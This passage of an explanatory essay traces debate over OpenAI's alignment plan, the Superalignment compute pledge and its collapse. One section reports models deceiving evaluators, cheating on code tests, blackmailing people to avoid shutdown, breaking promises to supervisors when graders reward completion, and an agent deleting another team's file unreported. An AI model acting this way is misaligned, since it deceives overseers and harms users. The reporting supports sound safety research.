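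The respondent who had asked about holding models back listed three ways the plan could still help. The assistants might be useful only for alignment, OpenAI might restrict general assistants to that purpose, or there might be enough time to solve alignment even if everyone used them for everything. The respondent believed none of these. In the respondent's view, an assistant that could do alignment research would probably be good at other AI research too, and nothing in OpenAI's record suggested it would restrict one. If there was enough time even with everyone using the assistants, people could presumably solve alignment without them.

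Another reader pointed out that this last step was wrong, because even if people were on course to run out of time, assistants could still save them by increasing alignment work relative to capabilities work. The respondent conceded the point and said instead that the outcome depends on how much the assistants speed up each kind of work and how well OpenAI can keep them out of capabilities research.

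Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs another 20 years of work and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If assistants make both five times faster, alignment takes four years and dangerous AI takes two, so dangerous AI still comes first. For alignment to come first, the assistants must speed it up more than twice as much as they speed up capabilities.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023) added Soares's point that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. If three of the 20 years in the example are of this kind, even an assistant that did all the other work instantly would be too late, because dangerous AI would arrive after two years.

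The post also argued that an unaligned AGI is much easier to build than an aligned one, so it would be surprising if an assistant helped safety more than it helped build unaligned AGI. It suggested either building an assistant that was better at alignment than at other research, or building a general one and letting only alignment researchers use it. Restricting access would take considerable security and competence, and commercial incentives would push a company to use the assistant for everything. The post called Leike's reply strange. If AI research will be automated anyway, that is a good reason to use the tools for alignment, but it does not make the outcome safe.

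By the end of the December exchange, the respondent agreed that alignment researchers should use AI assistants if the only choice was whether to use them. The respondent still objected to cases where making the assistants useful for alignment required advances that would also help capabilities and that OpenAI could not keep to itself. Leike's argument that he would not affect the overall pace applies to a team that adapts tools other people are building anyway, but not to a team that advances those tools.

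### Whether RLHF had already hastened commercial AI

Some critics thought that alignment researchers had already sped up AI in this way. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released at the end of November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that people could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution, and that techniques such as recursive reward modelling build on it directly.

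He did not think the research had sped up AI by much. He wrote that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. Holding it back would also have led people to underestimate what models could do, making later progress more abrupt. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

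One critic replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success less to RLHF than to the chat format, the ease of access and improvements in the underlying models that the public had not noticed.

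Christiano and the critic were closer than they first appeared. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5% to that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that more companies were now competing.

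They also disagreed over how much of the effect was due to RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the answers people rated highest, and a later version with reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but OpenAI may have used different data for each, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in early 2023. The critic believed Microsoft had not used RLHF and took the bad behavior as a sign that a commercial chatbot needed it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot poorly.

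Even the critic's estimate is a matter of months, which might be acceptable for a method that much later alignment work depended on. But Christiano expected small effects because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to make AI more capable. Neither reason applies to an automated researcher, which a company could copy thousands of times and assign to any project.

### What later models showed

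Developers used far more reinforcement learning after 2022, and some of the resulting models behaved as the critics had feared. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalled that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, that its successor o3 lied a lot, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests of its code. Most of these early models would readily blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. In 2025 Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, though he later said the memo had not aged well.

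He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In these, one model tries to lead another into misbehaving, for instance by threatening it with imminent shutdown, and a third model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one category of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail, to almost zero.

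This is evidence for Leike's approach, since the problems appeared early and developers could work on them. It does not fully answer Wentworth, because a model that has learned what auditors look for would also get better scores. Anthropic partly checked this by removing a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the final model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. Leike still called the audits very imperfect.

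In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested more directly whether good behaviour depends on a model's beliefs about what will be rewarded. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not complete its task without it.

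A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and this dependence grew during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to agree more with the grader on harmless matters of style.

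These results support the respondent who said that good behaviour in training reveals little about a model's aims. They do not show a model hiding a long-term plan, because the measure does not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The models also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. The experiment also weakens the claim that behavioural tests are useless, since the researchers could tell a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers by changing what the model believed.

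In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. A gap this large suggests that developers have a lot of control over this behaviour. But a model that seeks its grader's approval would also avoid cheating whenever it expected the grader to notice, so a low score does not rule out what Højmark and colleagues found.

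Leike and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, agree that the hardest problem has not arrived yet. Leike wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged current models to be fairly well aligned and noted that the misbehaviour found so far had been easy to detect, often because the models wrote down their bad reasoning. He was most worried about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business, because such training rewards gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance of this becoming catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and he thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to find out.

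Hubinger called handing the hard problems to an automated researcher "a very good plan", but not a reason for people to stop working on them. Aligning that researcher might require solving some of those problems, and a company in a race might not give it enough time.

The discontinuity that the critics feared had not occurred by early 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had left his safety job, found alignment easier than he had feared because developers could get it wrong repeatedly and learn from each failure. Leike likewise expected the automated researcher to emerge through many small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards step by step.

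The critics were largely right about who would use the assistants. The tools that now help alignment researchers are general-purpose, and companies also use them for capabilities research. Leike reported that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code by the end of 2025, and that the automation of AI research had begun. He warned that capabilities might then improve so fast that there would be little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

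As a rough indication of how much the tools were helping, he also reported an informal poll from late 2025 in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If the smaller teams could do as much with the tools as the full teams could without them, the tools raised each person's output by about 11 to 33%. Testing the respondent's restated argument would require comparing this with the same figure for capabilities researchers, which the poll did not measure.

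## Whether OpenAI could be relied on to carry out the plan

To carry out the plan, OpenAI would have to give alignment enough people and computing power, and hold back a more capable model if the research was not ready. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, posted a day after the August 2022 plan, OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton told LessWrong readers what he thought they could expect from the company.

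### Hilton's account of the company

Hilton wrote the post on his own initiative and said the views in it were his own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. Leike and eight others gave feedback. Hilton divided his claims into common impressions that were accurate, common impressions that were wrong, and personal opinions. He thought most informed people would agree with the first two parts and expected disagreement over the third.

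The first part conceded a lot to critics. OpenAI was trying to build AGI directly, and most of its researchers worked on capabilities. Hilton estimated that roughly 100 people worked on capabilities research, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, together about half the organisation. Most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most interpretability research had stopped after a group of staff left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Chris Olah, who had led that research, was one of the founders.

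Hilton then listed five misconceptions about OpenAI. One was that it did not work on aligning models too capable for people to supervise, which he countered by pointing to its work on book summaries and AI critics. Another was that it existed purely for profit. He replied that the board of a non-profit held the highest authority and that investors had agreed in writing that OpenAI's mission came before profit.

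He also denied that OpenAI was unaware of the dangers of a race. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders did not dismiss existential risk either, and noted that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun spending half his time on safety.

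The remaining misconception was that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. This count excluded the interpretability researchers, and Hilton later added a note that it did not give a complete picture of the split.

In the third part, Hilton wrote that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk and that their disagreements with critics were substantially empirical. They thought gradual progress was more likely than the critics did, had more hope of solving alignment through experiments on capable models, and worried more about malicious people building AGI. He expected that clear enough evidence would change their minds.

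He thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment, because additional alignment research would do more good than additional capabilities research. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down capabilities work, he guessed he would slow it down, though he was very unsure. He still called OpenAI a great place to work on reducing existential risk.

### What readers disputed

One commenter parodied Hilton's post as a defence of the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Adam Scholl thought the comparison went too far, since he expected Philip Morris to be more deliberately deceptive than Hilton. But he argued that the post had much the same effect as safetywashing, or making a company look safer than it is. He thought basically nobody believed that OpenAI existed purely for profit, was unaware of race dynamics or did no work on aligning very capable models. Another reader said the actual complaint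 about races was that OpenAI made them worse.

Scholl accepted the four-out-of-seven figure as technically true but thought it understated the exodus of safety-minded staff who considered the leadership reckless. Another commenter believed that many of those who left had worked in engineering and other roles, so a count of the alignment team would miss them.

Scholl's wider argument rested on OpenAI's record. The company had published evidence that larger models kept improving, then demonstrated the approach with products such as GPT-3, which encouraged others to follow. He saw no reason to expect the company to suddenly become cautious once the technology became dangerous, even though he believed its leaders were good people trying to make things go well.

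Before Scholl wrote, Hilton had answered the Philip Morris parody by warning that such rhetoric would discourage OpenAI employees from engaging with the alignment community. When others objected, he said he had meant other employees, and he apologised if the remark had sounded like a threat to withdraw. He worried that communication might break down between alignment researchers and the labs that might have to use their solutions.

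The staffing figures also caused an argument over which projects counted as alignment research. Hilton explained that the 30 alignment researchers included people on projects such as InstructGPT and WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, but not staff working on commercial products. One critic regarded both projects as mostly capabilities research and guessed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten full-time safety researchers. Counting the other 20 as capabilities researchers would raise the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers from about 3:1 to about 12:1.

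John Wentworth objected to the claim that evidence would change the leaders' minds, arguing that alignment is hard because the evidence may come too late. Hilton replied that by "empirical" he had meant disagreements about predictions rather than values, and that the leaders would respond to evidence of all kinds. He thought they knew most of Wentworth's arguments and had reached different conclusions. His reply did not answer Wentworth's point about timing.

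Wentworth also accused OpenAI of paying lip service to safety. He asked whether its researchers had really considered if a project would reduce the chance of extinction, and whether they would have dropped it if the answer was no. Paul Christiano said that members of the WebGPT team had discussed the risks with him early on, and he believed convincing arguments against the project would probably have stopped it. Wentworth agreed that this disproved his claim and corrected his comment. But Christiano also feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them, so his account is better evidence that the WebGPT team was sincere than that OpenAI could be relied on.

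### Six steps, and the pull of competition

In *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, posted at the end of December 2022, LessWrong user Akash listed what would have to happen for the plan to prevent a catastrophe. Akash then graded how well OpenAI's August post and Leike's December essay had dealt with each step.

| What had to happen | Akash's grade |
|---|---|
| OpenAI builds an assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
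| It uses the assistant mainly for alignment, and slows or stops capabilities research when necessary | Inadequate |
| It can evaluate the alignment strategies the assistant proposes | Unclear |
| It can tell when building a more powerful assistant is acceptable, and prevents anyone from doing so earlier | Unaddressed |
| It uses a powerful aligned system to end the period of acute danger | Unaddressed |
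| It has a plan for using AI to achieve a good future, and for deciding what that means | Unaddressed |

Akash expected failure at any step to be fatal, and the first five steps had to be finished before anyone else built an unaligned AGI. The last two grades are somewhat harsh, because Leike had proposed a way to do alignment research and had not tried to explain how people should use its results. The fourth is a more serious omission. If each model helps align its successor, the plan needs a rule for when to build the successor and someone with the authority to enforce it. Akash asked who at OpenAI would make that decision, and by what process.

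Akash supported the goal of building assistants but expected companies to use them mainly for capabilities research. By Hilton's count, OpenAI already had more than three times as many people working on capabilities as on alignment. Competition would add to the pressure to favour capabilities. If another laboratory was a few months behind, every month OpenAI's assistants spent on alignment would increase the chance that the other laboratory, perhaps a less careful one, would overtake it. Even a rumour that a rival was close could add to this pressure.

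Good intentions could also create pressure to build more capable models. Suppose an assistant doubles the speed of alignment research, and a researcher thinks a slightly larger model would make the research ten times faster. Building the larger model would then look like a safety measure. If assistants could also help cure diseases or reduce poverty, there would be more pressure to improve and release them.

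Leike had argued that everyone developing AGI has an incentive to align it with themselves. Akash replied that developers also want to make money, satisfy investors and beat competitors they consider less responsible. Akash added that they would not know for certain whether a system was aligned, so people who wanted it to be safe could still disagree about whether to go ahead.

On AXRP in 2023, Leike said that if automation helped capabilities and alignment research equally, alignment would gain more because its community was smaller. This depends on what "equally" means. If assistants tripled everyone's output, Hilton's 100 capabilities and 30 alignment researchers would do the work of 300 and 90, and the ratio would stay the same. If assistants instead added the work of 1,000 people to each side, the totals would be 1,100 and 1,030, which is almost even.

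The second case requires the company to give each side the computing power to run 1,000 assistants. Leike expected such requests to be fairly easy. Akash quoted a passage from the December essay in which Leike wrote that asking for more resources is much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. Akash agreed but thought OpenAI would still have to ask people to stop, because the assistants could do either kind of work.

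### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that Sutskever and Leike would lead a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. It aimed to solve the core technical challenges in that time, and counted convincing other researchers as part of solving them.

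Leike said on AXRP that the four-year deadline was ambitious but seemed achievable, and soon enough for the result to be useful if AI advanced quickly. He wanted to know within two years which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building one within three. The team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year. He doubted that it would exceed 100 before the deadline, because he expected most of the growth to come from AI workers.

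Leike said that 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" was large enough to show that the company was serious, and plausibly more than all other investments in alignment combined. He said a much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep its promise while still training leading models. "Secured to date" covered the computing power OpenAI already had and everything it had ordered. Leike did not know whether the team would need its full 20%, but was fairly optimistic that it could get more if it had a good use for it.

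Leike also described how commercial pressure might gradually make a company less cautious. In his example, a new system is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and releasing it would earn a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week, then another, while the experts' tests remain inconclusive. Leike thought the way to avoid this was to get much better at measuring alignment. He also wanted independent auditors, since people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He said that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

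In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) called the pledge a meaningful commitment, far larger than anyone had expected, but he was deeply sceptical of the research plan. Like earlier critics, he thought the automated researcher could also do capabilities work. He argued that using each system to align the next could pass on errors, as in a game of telephone. His greatest fear was that OpenAI would wrongly believe it had succeeded and build a superintelligence. He also wanted to know what the company would do if it knew it had no solution.

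Leike replied in the comments that his team was not trying to teach models to do research. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates programming languages into machine code. Programmers write a minimal one by hand, then use it to build a better one. He answered the game of telephone objection by arguing that if an AI system suggests a new technique and people use it to align the next system, people are still doing the aligning.

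As Mowshowitz noticed, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would become a smaller share of its total as that total grew. If the total doubled every year, for example, the share would fall from 20% to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

### How the team ended

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned days later. The company then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

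Kahn (2024), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Six people familiar with the team's work told him anonymously that it got far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

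One source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with most of the computing power coming in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a small allocation in the first year would not by itself have broken the promise. OpenAI's announcement had also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, while Kahn's sources described only one team's share.

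These ambiguities make it harder to say exactly when OpenAI broke its word, but its conduct is still not very reassuring. OpenAI had called the team its main research bet on the problem, yet according to the sources it refused the team computing power even though the team's total never came near 20%. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The amounts come from anonymous sources, but Leike's public complaint supports the claim of a shortage. It also suggests that he had been too optimistic about how easily an alignment team could get more resources.

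The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the non-profit's board, with Sutskever's support, fired Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled and Altman returned, while Sutskever and several other directors left the board. These sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

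OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already answered Leike's criticism publicly. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing and close feedback on models under development more than theoretical ways to make future systems safe. That strategy is defensible, and Leike also valued learning from current models, but testing them could not fully replace Superalignment's work of preparing for systems that people could not supervise.

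### Hilton's later judgements

Hilton had left OpenAI by the time the team ended. He reviewed his post in December 2023 and thought it was somewhat out of date, because OpenAI had since explained its approach to safety more fully. Readers had found the post more defensive than he intended. He most regretted mentioning the Anthropic split, which he didn't need in order to show that OpenAI still had alignment researchers.

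When he wrote that review, Hilton was still bound by an agreement not to disparage OpenAI. The company had required departing employees to sign such agreements, and they risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision on shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company soon released most former employees, including Hilton, from the agreements. Hilton called their wide use highly inappropriate, especially because people could not disclose them, but he thought their effect depended on how constrained each person felt.

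That month a reader asked Hilton how he now saw the post, since parts of it seemed clearly false. Hilton replied that, judged by what was true in 2022, all the individual points held up except his opinions that the leadership cared about reducing existential risk and that disagreements with its strategy were substantially empirical. He had become less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about. He also thought he might have overstated how good a place OpenAI was to work on existential risk, and the overall message now seemed off to him.

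Hilton's factual claims held up under this review, including the staffing count and the four members who had stayed. The post's main weaknesses in 2022 were therefore its judgement of people's motives and a true but potentially misleading figure about the Anthropic split. Other parts became outdated. Hilton had cited Sutskever's safety work as evidence of the leadership's concern, but Sutskever had since left the company. The non-profit board had the authority Hilton described, but it could not sustain its dismissal of Altman when the staff opposed it.

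In March 2026 Hilton added a warning to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* because people were still reading it. He wrote that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He also warned that the company and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements "designed to obscure the truth". He still roughly endorsed his May 2024 assessment of what had been accurate in 2022, though his views had become somewhat more negative. He gave no examples, so the warning is weaker evidence about any particular statement than the reporting on the computing pledge. But it came from a former employee who had once defended the intentions of OpenAI's leaders to sceptical readers.
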